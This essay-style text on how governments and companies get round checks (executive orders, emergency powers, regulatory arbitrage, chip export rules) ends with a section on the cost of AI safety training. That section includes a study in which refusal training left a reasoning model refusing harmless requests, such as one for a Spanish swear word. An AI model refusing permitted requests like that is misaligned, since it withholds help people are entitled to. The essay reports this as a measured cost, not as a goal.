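The evidence gives little support to the idea that constraints make states lose wars. It also does not prove that constraints make them win, since democracies have many other advantages. Constraints most plausibly help when they improve leaders' judgement and make their promises more credible, through the threat of removal, other people's freedom to report bad news, and lenders' confidence that the government cannot easily cancel its debts. Vetoes over individual measures are more likely to slow a state down.

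Veto players can delay aid to an ally. President Biden asked Congress for about $61 billion for Ukraine in October 2023, but opponents in the House of Representatives held it up until April 2024. Ukrainian troops ran short of shells that winter and lost the town of Avdiivka. Yet veto players can also make a country a better ally. Ajin Choi, one of the critics whom Desch answered in 2003, thinks that alliances of democracies fight more effectively partly because of their veto players. A promise to an ally, like one to investors, is more credible when it is hard to break. Congress's power over spending delayed the aid to Ukraine, but it would also have made a promise of aid more credible once Congress had made one.

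The timing of a check matters too. Desch quotes Chaim Herzog, later president of Israel, on Prime Minister Golda Meir's practice of governing with a few confidants. Herzog thought this left nobody to offer an alternative view before the surprise attack of October 1973, but that it became an asset once the war had begun. Desch also notes that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all centralised power heavily during the Second World War.

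During the Second World War, Britain gave up many checks on its government, but Parliament kept the power to remove the prime minister. In May 1940, after a failed campaign in Norway, so many members of Neville Chamberlain's own party voted against his government or abstained that he resigned as prime minister. Within two weeks Parliament passed a law in a single day that gave his successor, Winston Churchill, sweeping powers over people and property. Parliament also postponed the general election until 1945, but the House of Commons could still have removed Churchill as it had Chamberlain.

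## How blocked governments get round their own checks

In 1940 the British Parliament passed a law that openly lifted many of the checks on Churchill's government. A government that cannot get such a law may look for another way to reach its goal. The manager of the block of flats has the same problem if the treasurer refuses to sign for a £1,500 roof repair. She could find a cheaper repair that he will accept (lawful adaptation), ask the residents to raise her £500 limit (open repeal), pay the roofer without a signature (plain violation), or split the job into three £500 invoices, none of which needs a signature.

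Splitting the invoices is circumvention, which means reaching a blocked goal by a route the check does not cover. Circumvention is often legal, and the rule formally remains although it no longer constrains anybody. Poland's confederated Sejm lawfully circumvented the liberum veto, while Article VII of the American Constitution was closer to a violation of the old amendment rule.

An actor will evade a check when

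cost of complying > cost of evading + (chance of being caught × penalty)

The cost of complying includes whatever the actor loses by giving up or delaying the goal. Suppose complying costs 10, evading costs 3, the chance of being caught is 0.2 and the penalty is 20. The expected cost of evasion is then 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 7, so the actor evades. Raising the chance of detection to 0.4 increases that cost to 11, so the actor complies. The actor would also comply if the chance of detection stayed at 0.2 but the cost of complying fell to 6.

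Adding a check can backfire by making it easier to evade every check than to satisfy them all. Suppose each check takes 3 units of effort to satisfy, and a single bypass that avoids them all takes 7. An actor facing two checks will satisfy both, which takes 6 units. A third check raises the total to 9, so the actor will evade all three. Companies can sometimes evade checks by moving abroad, but governments have to find routes through their own institutions or through agreements with other governments.

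### Courts and agencies

Tsebelis predicts that power will pass to judges when lawmakers cannot agree to overrule them. He points out that the U.S. Supreme Court, not Congress, made the first decisions on school desegregation, privacy and abortion. In Europe, the Court of Justice pushed integration forward while governments still needed unanimity to pass laws. In 1979, for example, it ruled against Germany for keeping out a French liqueur that contained too little alcohol under German rules. From then on, countries generally had to admit goods that were legal in another member state, even if governments had never agreed on a common standard.

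Tsebelis's explanation needs adjusting because these American rulings interpreted the constitution. Congress could not have reversed them with an ordinary law, however few veto players it faced. Reversing them would have taken a constitutional amendment, which needs the support of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. Similarly, European governments had to agree unanimously to change the treaty behind the liqueur ruling, even after 1987. The relevant veto players are those who would have to agree to reverse a ruling, and there may be many more of them than for an ordinary law. A later court can still reverse a ruling alone, as the Supreme Court did with abortion in 2022.

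Agencies can also act when legislation is blocked. In December 2010 a bill to give legal status to people who had come to the United States illegally as children failed in the Senate, where it had 55 of the 60 votes it needed. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security issued a memorandum that protected many of them from deportation. Kaufman and Rogowski, in *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*, call it one of the most visible unilateral actions of Barack Obama's presidency. But a memorandum cannot give anyone permanent legal status, and the next administration tried to end the programme.

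### Presidents who move first

Presidents can also act by executive order, an instruction to officials that has the force of law unless it conflicts with a statute or the constitution. Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, explain why this helps a blocked president. A bill has to survive every veto point in Congress. If the president acts first, Congress has to pass a bill to undo the action, and any one veto point can stop that bill. The president can also veto the bill, and Congress has overridden only about 7% of vetoes.

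Suppose a country admits 10,000 refugees a year. The president wants 90,000 and the middle member of Congress wants 40,000. The member whose vote decides whether Congress can override a veto wants 60,000. If only Congress can change the number, it passes a law for 40,000, and the president signs because 40,000 is better than 10,000. A president who can set the number by order will choose 60,000. Most members would prefer a lower number but lack the two-thirds needed to override a veto. If the president chose 75,000 instead, the deciding member would accept any number from 45,000 to 75,000, so Congress could override a veto and set the number at 45,000.

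Presidents gain from acting alone but cannot get everything they want. Moe and Howell think their model understates presidential power, because members of Congress care more about their own districts than about defending Congress, and struggle to organise any response.

An executive can sometimes get its way by threatening to act alone. *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020) describes how a 1942 law gave Franklin Roosevelt power over prices but exempted farm products. He threatened to control farm prices on his own authority if Congress did not act, and Congress passed the legislation he wanted.

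### Does gridlock lead to more orders?

Gridlock makes it harder for presidents to get laws through Congress, which should push them towards executive orders. But a hostile Congress is also more likely to notice those orders and punish the president for them.

| Situation | Cost of complying | Cost of evading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly Congress | 6 | 7 | Complies |
| Hostile Congress that cannot monitor the president | 10 | 7 | Evades |
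| Hostile Congress that monitors the president | 10 | 11 | Complies |
| The same Congress, but the president uses a less visible route | 10 | 7 | Evades |

Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, found that presidents issued 55% more executive orders a year under divided government than under unified government between 1905 and 1944, but 10% fewer between 1945 and 2013. They attribute this change to Congress becoming better at supervising the executive. In 1914 its committees had only slightly more than 300 staff, and Congress often borrowed experts from the agencies. A 1935 law made the government publish executive orders, and a 1946 reform gave committees more professional staff.

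The earlier period covers only 40 years, and much else changed in the 1940s. However, Bolton and Thrower also found that the effect of divided government varied with congressional spending and the size of committee staffs, which supports their explanation. A capable Congress also writes tighter laws for presidents it distrusts and gives more discretion to those it trusts. Some orders under unified government therefore use power that Congress meant to hand over, and are not circumvention.

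Other studies also suggest that legislatures limit what executives can do alone. Chiou and Rothenberg (2014), in *Executive orders are not a viable route around political gridlock*, found that the pattern of significant orders from 1947 to 2003 best fits a model in which the parties in Congress constrain the president. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019), in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*, examined nearly 25,000 orders by state governors. They argue that governors are freer to act alone when polarisation is high and majorities are narrow, because the legislature then struggles to retaliate.

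Kaufman and Rogowski think studies of executive orders miss much of what presidents do. They collected 33,921 presidential directives from 1946 to 2020, including memoranda, which the government does not have to publish. Executive orders and proclamations made up 67% of directives under unified government but only 52% under divided government. Among directives that a text-analysis model rated as significant, the gap was about six percentage points after accounting for differences between presidents, subjects and stages of the term. The gap disappeared for minor directives, as one would expect if presidents were avoiding attention.

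Presidents issued about 25% more significant directives, counting all types, in years of divided government. This supports the view that gridlock increases unilateral action, but the data cannot show how many orders presidents dropped for fear of Congress. Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone* discusses these results alongside research by Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner, who find that significant unilateral actions remain scarce because presidents fear the public's reaction.

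Divided government cannot explain the recent surge in executive orders. Pew Research Center (2025) counted 221 by President Trump between January and 15 December 2025, one more than in his whole first term, although his party controlled both houses of Congress. *Executive (Dis)Order*, by the advocacy group States United, puts his second-term total at 292, compared with 276 for Obama in eight years. Republicans still lacked the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, so gridlock may have played some part. But many of these orders concerned how the government runs itself, and a president may prefer orders because they are quicker. Overall, there is stronger evidence that gridlock changes which instruments presidents use than that it makes them act alone more often.

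### Emergency powers

Governments can use emergency laws to get round a legislature that has refused their requests. In early 2019, after a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border instead of the $5.7 billion he wanted. He declared a national emergency so that he could use money meant for military construction. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed their resolution. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, short of the two-thirds required.

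Under the original National Emergencies Act of 1976, a majority of each house of Congress could end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that legislative vetoes of this kind were unconstitutional, and in 1985 Congress changed the law to require a resolution that the president can veto. A president can now keep an emergency going with the support of slightly more than a third of one house.

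European Union governments have repeatedly used Article 122, an emergency provision that allows financial help for a member state facing natural disasters or exceptional circumstances, according to the Austrian central bank (OeNB 2011). In 2010 they used it to set up a rescue fund in the euro crisis. That December they agreed to create a permanent fund by changing the treaty. They also declared that they would stop using Article 122 to protect the euro area's stability, according to the European Policy Centre's *Adding pieces to the European economic governance puzzle*. In 2015 they used the 2010 fund again for an emergency loan to Greece. In 2025 they used Article 122 to freeze Russia's assets by majority vote.

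### A treaty outside the institution

The euro area's Fiscal Compact of 2012 is an example of governments leaving a blocked institution to make an agreement elsewhere. During the debt crisis, Germany and France wanted to put stricter rules on budget deficits into the EU treaties, but any member could veto the change. The European Policy Centre's *Post Summit Analysis* (2011) describes the British prime minister, David Cameron, arriving in Brussels with a list of conditions, above all that some decisions on financial services should move from majority voting to unanimity. He was offering not to veto the treaty change if Britain gained a veto over those decisions.

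The other governments refused and wrote a separate treaty instead. Kovacheva (2011), in *Eurozone Plus Creates a Fiscal Compact Outside the EU*, reported that the 17 euro countries and six others were ready to sign at once. Tsebelis and Hahm (2014), in *Suspending vetoes*, trace six drafts of the treaty, which 25 of the 27 EU members eventually accepted.

The drafts of the Fiscal Compact dealt with the danger that a signatory might fail to ratify it. Kreilinger (2012) shows that the number of euro countries that had to ratify the treaty for it to take effect moved from 9 to 15 and then to 12. With the final threshold of 12, up to five of the 17 could have refused without stopping the others. Countries still had a reason to ratify, because only those that did could apply to the new permanent rescue fund. The treaty came into force in January 2013.

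Majority voting would have overridden Britain's veto and bound it to rules it had rejected. The bypass left Britain unbound, but reduced its influence over the result and changed the balance among the countries that took part. OSW (2012), a Polish research institute, concluded that the euro countries had accepted that France and Germany would set the direction of reform, and warned that the European Commission and Parliament might lose influence.

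### Deadlock and the fall of democracies

The political scientist Juan Linz argued in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990) that if a presidential government can find no way round a deadlock, the constitution itself may be in danger. Voters elect both the president and the legislature, so each can claim to speak for the people, and no democratic principle settles which is right. Both also serve fixed terms, so a president and a hostile congress may be stuck with each other for years, whereas a parliament can replace a prime minister who has lost its support. Linz feared that the army would then step in to settle the dispute.

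Chile's Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 with about 36% of the vote, and his coalition never had a majority in Congress. His government used a little-known 1932 decree to take over many companies without asking Congress for new laws. In August 1973 the lower house accused him of breaking the constitution. Less than three weeks later the army overthrew him and closed Congress. Bypassing Congress probably made the conflict worse, although economic collapse and American hostility to Allende also contributed.

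José Antonio Cheibub replied to Linz in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007). He agreed that presidential democracies had broken down more often than parliamentary ones but denied that presidential institutions were the cause. Democracies that follow military dictatorships are more fragile, whatever their constitution, and they have more often been presidential. Cheibub also found that presidents without a majority often form coalitions, much as prime ministers do, and that presidential democracies were no more likely to fall in situations prone to deadlock.

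Cheibub's evidence weakens Linz's general claim, and with it Tsebelis's prediction that presidential regimes with many veto players will be less stable. But deadlock may still be dangerous in a country whose army is already inclined to intervene, because a quarrel between president and congress could give the generals an excuse to do so.

### What a bypass restores and removes

In 1948 President Truman ordered the armed forces to end racial segregation, when southern senators could block civil rights laws. Six years earlier, President Roosevelt had used the same kind of power to begin the internment of about 120,000 Japanese Americans and Japanese immigrants. Moe and Howell list both orders as examples of presidents making law alone. Congress might not have stopped the internment, since it soon passed a law to enforce Roosevelt's order, but hearings beforehand would have given opponents a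 chance to challenge the army's claims.

In the screening model, getting round a check does most harm when the check is good at telling good proposals from bad ones. The first check in the example stopped 6 good proposals and 20 bad ones. If half of each kind got round it, 3 good and 10 bad proposals would go ahead, and the net gain would fall from 34 to 27. Bypassing a poorer check, which stopped 24 good proposals and 20 bad ones, would do less harm if the same share got through.

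The people most likely to bypass a check are those who lose most by complying with it. They may include both a minister desperate to build hospitals and a president who expects to go to prison after leaving office. A penalty that would stop someone who cares little about the outcome may not stop either of them.

Courts can sometimes restore the check, but slowly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush ordered military trials for suspected terrorists. Howell's *Power without Persuasion* describes this as building a parallel judicial system. The Supreme Court ruled against these tribunals in 2006, nearly five years after the order, and within months Congress passed a law authorising new ones.

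A time limit can make a bypass safer by requiring the government to win support again to keep its powers. The limit works badly if one player can block every renewal, as Hungary could with the freeze on Russian assets. If a majority can renew the powers, the government can still act quickly in an emergency, but it cannot prolong the emergency with only minority support.

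## Moving to jurisdictions with weaker rules

A company that dislikes a rule can sometimes move to a place where the rule does not apply, or arrange its business so that a weaker rule covers it. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage. The law professor Victor Fleischer defines it as exploiting a gap between what a deal does economically and how the law treats it, a definition reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010). People restructure the deal to make compliance cheaper while earning much the same. If enough companies do this, governments may weaken their own rules to keep them, which critics call a race to the bottom.

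### When moving pays

A company can move an activity, for example by closing a factory in one country and opening one in another. It can also relabel what it does. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an American bank generally needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of home loans, but only $1.6 million to hold top-rated securities backed by similar loans. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) describes how the internet radio company Pandora bought an ordinary broadcasting station to pay lower music royalties.

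A company can also choose a friendlier court or regulator without moving its business. Shortly before the EU's strict privacy law took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe. This put those users under a weaker law without changing the service.

Like any way of getting around rules, moving to a jurisdiction with weaker ones benefits a company only if it costs less than complying. That depends on how easily the company can move, how much the two sets of rules differ, and whether it can still reach its customers from the new jurisdiction.

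Suppose a carmaker sells 60,000 cars a year in a country with strict pollution rules and 40,000 elsewhere, and the rules add £500 to the cost of each car. If the rules apply to factories in the country and the carmaker builds all its cars there, compliance costs £50 million a year, and it will move production abroad if that costs less. If the rules apply to cars sold in the country, moving the factory saves nothing on the 60,000 sold there. The carmaker could save £20 million a year by making a dirtier version for its other customers, but if designing and producing a second version costs £25 million a year, it will sell the clean car everywhere. It would stop selling in the strict country only if its annual profit there, before the cost of the rules, were below the £50 million it would save by making only the dirtier car.

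CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) lists other constraints on moving that Fleischer identified, including transaction costs, professional and ethical standards, and politics. Pollman adds that public anger can make a move expensive, and that a company that moves for one law becomes subject to the jurisdiction's other laws too. Facebook had managed its users' data from Ireland to benefit from low taxes, which also made the data subject to European privacy law. It escaped that law by moving the data without moving everything else.

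### Delaware and company law

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its headquarters are, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies have chosen Delaware, which earns large sums in franchise tax. Ahdieh (2012) recounts the classic dispute about this system. William Cary condemned it as a race for the bottom, in which states weaken shareholders' protection from managers. Ralph Winter replied that state law gives shareholders what they want, because companies governed by rules that are bad for shareholders would find it harder to raise money.

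*The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* (Kahan 2023) argues that the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest and that the evidence is almost certain to be inconclusive. Share prices rise by about 1% when companies announce a move to another state, which supports Winter's view. But shareholders have to approve these moves, so managers may never propose the harmful ones. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell report that states with more laws protecting managers from takeovers attract more companies, which supports Cary's view, but Kahan cites a later study that found the opposite.

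Kahan also doubts that most states are competing for incorporations, because they would earn little from winning them. Nevada is an exception. It offers very lax rules, and in 2003 it raised its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100. It now attracts about 6–7% of companies that incorporate outside their home state. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that Delaware faces a greater threat from the federal government than from other states, since the federal government can take over company law whenever an issue becomes important enough.

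Delaware's position came under pressure in early 2024, when one of its judges cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla and the company moved to Texas. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, and five that moved in. The departures are a small share of the nearly 3,600 listed companies of that size in the United States. Delaware attracted 87% of new listings in the first half of 2026, up from 77% in 2025. Its share by market value was only 7%, because SpaceX listed as a Texas company.

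Of the twelve companies that left Delaware in those six months, six had one shareholder with more than a third of the votes. This fits the forecast in *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three* (Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal, 2026) that Delaware will keep companies with many small shareholders while Nevada and Texas attract those with a controlling owner. It also supports Cary's worry, at least for these companies, since a controlling owner needs less support from the shareholders whom weaker rules might harm. When ownership is spread out, shareholders can vote down a move. At Archer Aviation, only 31% backed leaving for Texas.

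More companies have announced moves than have completed them. Daily Journal's *The race for corporate America* reports 29 announced moves to Texas and Nevada by the middle of 2026, although some of those companies were leaving states other than Delaware. A threat to leave can also work without a move. ISS-Corporate's *DExit* notes that Meta had publicly discussed leaving before Delaware's legislators passed a law in March 2025 that made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with controlling owners. Meta would have topped Analysis Group's list of the largest moves, but it had not completed a move by July 2026. The new law covers every Delaware company, including those that never threatened to leave.

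### Banks and ships

Money moves more easily than factories. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2011) tracked lending by banks from 26 countries to borrowers in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. Lending grew by 2.9% a year on average and, other things equal, grew about 2.25 percentage points faster to the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than to the country with the most. Banks from strict countries were also more likely to open branches in lenient ones.

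Lax rules were not enough to attract the money, though. Houston and colleagues found that inflows grew about 1.2 percentage points more slowly where banks had to disclose more, and about six points faster where creditors had stronger legal rights, for a typical difference between countries in each measure. Differences in bank regulation had much stronger effects when the borrowing country was rich and protected property well. Banks seem to want light supervision in places where they can rely on the courts. Houston and colleagues warn that governments may also have changed their rules in response to the flows, although the results held up in several tests designed to address this.

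*Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) examines 916 cross-border takeovers and finds that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than the home countries of the banks they bought. The buyers may have been escaping supervision, or better-supervised banks may have been taking over weaker ones. Karolyi concludes that not every form of regulatory arbitrage is a cause for concern.

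Shipping looks like the clearest race to the bottom. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country with low taxes and loose rules, known as a flag of convenience, and keep sailing the same routes. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) shows that Greek, Chinese and Japanese companies own the largest fleets, while Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registers. Those three registers hold about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity. The newspaper To Vima reported that only 562 of the 5,124 Greek-owned ships flew the Greek flag in January 2025.

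Yet the ships under these flags are not as bad as a simple race to the bottom would predict. European countries and Canada inspect foreign ships in their ports under an agreement called the Paris MoU and detain unsafe ones. The figures below, from the Paris MoU's *White List* (2026), cover 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Share detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
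| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% |

All five are on the White List, the best of three grades, although Panama would have dropped a grade with about 30 more detentions. Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained* explains that a flag's grade feeds into the risk rating of each of its ships, so registering bad ships can worsen the ratings of a country's good ones. DeSombre's *Flagging Standards* describes a race to the middle. Ports, trade unions and governments push lenient registers to improve by shutting the worst ships out of trade, while traditional maritime countries have lowered their standards somewhat by setting up second registers.

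Port inspections miss some problems because owners may send their best ships to Europe, and because inspectors can find a broken fire door but can't tell who will pay for an oil spill. Vuillemey shows in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* that shipping firms increasingly put each vessel in its own company, which limits what victims can recover, and use "last-voyage flags" to avoid responsibility for scrapping. The owner of a ship headed for scrapping has no reason to care whether European ports will admit it again. Standards rose where owners needed something from a strict country, but elsewhere owners kept taking advantage of weaker rules.

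### Pollution and the spread of strict rules

Economists have looked for pollution havens, places that attract dirty industries by regulating them less. The effects they find are often small, because most factories spend much more on wages, materials and transport than on controlling pollution. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied about 130 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. When the cost of controlling pollution rose by 1%, net imports rose by about 0.4% from Canada and 0.2% from Mexico. But for the 20 industries hit hardest by regulation, its costs accounted for more than half of the growth in trade.

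Rema Hanna found that American multinationals facing stricter air pollution rules increased their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by about 9%. They did not favour poor countries, which does not fit well with the idea that they were seeking the weakest rules. Polluting industries that can move easily do respond to stricter rules, so an average across all industries can hide losses in a few of them.

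Strict rules can also spread, which David Vogel called the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). Federal law allows California to set tougher car emission standards than the rest of the country, and other states may adopt them. Carmakers did not want to lose so many customers, so they learned to build cleaner cars, and national standards later moved towards California's. But California needs the federal government's permission to set its own standards. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling the approval for California's plan to phase out new petrol cars, and the state sued.

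*The Brussels Effect* (Anu Bradford, 2020) describes a wider version. The EU can set standards for the world when its market is too large to give up, its officials can enforce strict rules, its consumers cannot move elsewhere, and companies find it impractical to make separate versions. These conditions explain why the effect is weak for bank lending, where capital can leave easily, and why companies responded differently to the EU's 2018 privacy law. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide, while Facebook, which could make a second version cheaply, separated its users by location.

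### AI companies and European rules

AI companies sell software over the internet, so they can easily withhold a product from one region. Threats to leave have often ended in a compromise or a delay. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave.

Apple released its AI features for iPhones in the EU about five months later than in the US, blaming a competition law for the delay. From 2024, Meta refused to license companies and individuals based in the EU to use versions of its Llama models that could interpret images, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, and its main dispute with European officials was over the use of personal data for training. European users lost something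 in both cases, but neither shows much about the drawbacks of safety rules, because the companies were objecting to competition and privacy law.

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

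A company can also try to stay below a rule's threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer planning 1.1 × 10^25 operations could cut the run by a tenth and avoid the EU presumption. Outsiders would struggle to prove why it did so, because developers also want cheaper training.

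Computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, so some models may fall below a threshold even if their developers aren't trying to avoid it. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that it could improve a model with less computing power by doing more training after the first stage. Lawmakers partly anticipated this. California counts later training towards its limit, and the European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold if it is capable enough.

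### Chips made for the limit

Nvidia's response to American export controls on AI chips is a clear example of designing products to fall within a legal limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of very powerful chips that could exchange data with one another at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then lawfully sold China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the government closed the gap by dropping the speed test and adding a limit based on computing power relative to chip area. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new rule.

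Chinese companies can also do their computing abroad instead of bringing chips into China. The controls mainly cover where chips go, so a Chinese company may be able to rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia that it could not legally build at home. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia. The House of Representatives voted in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access. Such a rule would make cloud companies check who their customers are and what they are doing, which is harder than inspecting a shipment.

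Some buyers break the law. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that they had exported or tried to export illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The range is so wide that nobody can say precisely how much the controls achieve, but evasion costs money, and some Chinese developers still complain that they have too little computing power.

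The government can also relax the rule. The same month, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the revenue. American companies had argued that China would otherwise buy from Huawei or develop its own chips faster.

### States competing, and Washington overriding them

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that the bill covered anyone doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by leaving. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, which relies more on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. New York then modelled parts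 of its own law on California's, while Texas passed a much narrower AI law in 2025.

AI companies have more to gain from one federal law than from moving between states. An early version of Congress's 2025 budget bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the government would have to win those cases or persuade Congress to act. This fits Roe's account of Delaware, in which the federal government puts more pressure on a state than other states do.

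### What it costs to close the gaps

Tying rules to the market served, as the AI Act and port inspections do, removes the incentive to move production to avoid them. But customers may wait for a product or never get it, and regulators have to examine companies whose offices and records are abroad. People in other countries may also end up living under standards they had no vote on. These rules don't cover harm that crosses the border without a sale. For example, the AI Act would not have applied to a model that its developer never sold in the EU, even if someone outside the EU used it to attack a European hospital.

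Governments can instead recognise one another's approvals, as EU countries had to do for most goods after the Cassis de Dijon ruling of 1979. This saves companies from repeating the same tests, but also lets them choose the most lenient regulator. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, it turns a hierarchy, where every regulator must approve, into a polyarchy, where one approval is enough. It therefore works best between countries whose regulators are about equally good.

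A minimum standard that every regulator must apply prevents firms from moving to jurisdictions with rules below it. But each government that has to agree to the standard is a veto player, and those that profit from weak rules have a reason to refuse or to demand a low standard. A shared standard can also spread a mistake. Low capital requirements for top-rated mortgage securities encouraged banks in both America and Europe to hold them, so the losses in 2008 hit many banks at once.

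Controls on a scarce input don't require every country to agree. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and they depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so the United States could restrict China's supply with the help of a few allies. The countries that control the input lose sales and give the buyer a strong reason to make its own, which would eventually end the control. They also gain a veto over other people's projects, including useful ones, because a chip that could train a dangerous model could also train one that detects cancer.

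## What safety constraints cost an AI system

Developers also put checks on AI systems. They train a system to refuse dangerous requests, screen its answers with other software, and make it ask a person before taking certain steps. The alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safe. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguished getting developers to pay the tax from finding ways to reduce it.

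Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), written when he worked at OpenAI, describes three such taxes. The performance tax is the loss in the system's performance. The development tax is the money, computing power and staff time that go into alignment. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release.

Leike's rough guess was that aligning InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months, but by late 2022 OpenAI could do the same work in three by reusing code and data. Leike did not expect that saving to last, because he thought more capable models would need new methods once people struggled to judge the models' work.

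Leike suggested measuring the performance tax by the extra computing power needed to restore the original performance. If the safer system has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts at one question in ten, the tax is 30%. (Leike says 40%, but he counts the first attempt as extra.) He thought even a 10% tax could drive customers to a competitor.

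### Reasoning lost in safety training

In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues measured how much safety training reduces the performance of models that reason step by step before answering. They further trained one such model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning in one version of the training data and much longer reasoning in the other.

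| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned step-by-step reasoning | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned step-by-step reasoning | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals removed nearly all the harmful answers, but the model then did worse on these tests than it had before it learned to reason. The long refusals lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the harmful requests. In a third model, the long refusals lowered the score on one test by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers at all.

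These were small training runs on openly available models, and commercial developers may do better. One of the three tests has only 30 problems. The measure of harm is also crude, since one of the "harmful" questions that Huang and colleagues print asks for a Spanish swear word, and many people would call it a mistake to refuse.

### Young's geometric model

The loss varied so much between these runs that it raises the question of whether any loss is necessary. Young (2026) gives a mathematical answer in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which we can treat as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in this space. For example, shifting the numbers in one direction makes the model refuse more often.

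Let v be the safety direction, an arrow of length 1. Each capability, such as mathematics, has its own arrow, which points the way a small shift would most improve the model's score. Together these arrows span a space C. The tax rate is the squared length of the shadow that v casts on C, which mathematicians call its projection:

τ = ‖P_C v‖²

Suppose there are two dimensions, the only capability lies along the first axis, and the safety arrow is (−0.6, 0.8). The arrow's shadow on the first axis has length 0.6, so the tax rate is 0.6² = 0.36. Suppose also that developers limit how far a model can drift from its original behaviour, so training can shift the numbers by a distance of at most 10. A shift of 10 along the safety arrow improves safety by 10 and reduces the capability by 6. A shift of 10 along the second axis improves safety by 8 and does not change the capability.

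In general, if B is the largest shift allowed, the most safety a developer can gain without changing any capability is

B√(1 − τ)

By Pythagoras' theorem, √(1 − τ) is the length of the part of v that lies outside C. If safety is at right angles to every capability, the shadow has length zero, the tax rate is zero and the developer can get the full safety gain without changing any capability. If the rate is 1, every safety gain changes at least one capability.

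Young says that any safety gain then requires a loss of capability, but this does not follow, because squaring removes the sign. If the safety arrow were (0.6, 0.8), the tax rate would still be 0.36, yet a shift along the arrow would improve the capability by 6. Young does allow elsewhere for a "negative tax", where progress on a capability also improves safety. The rate therefore measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, not whether improving one helps or harms the other.

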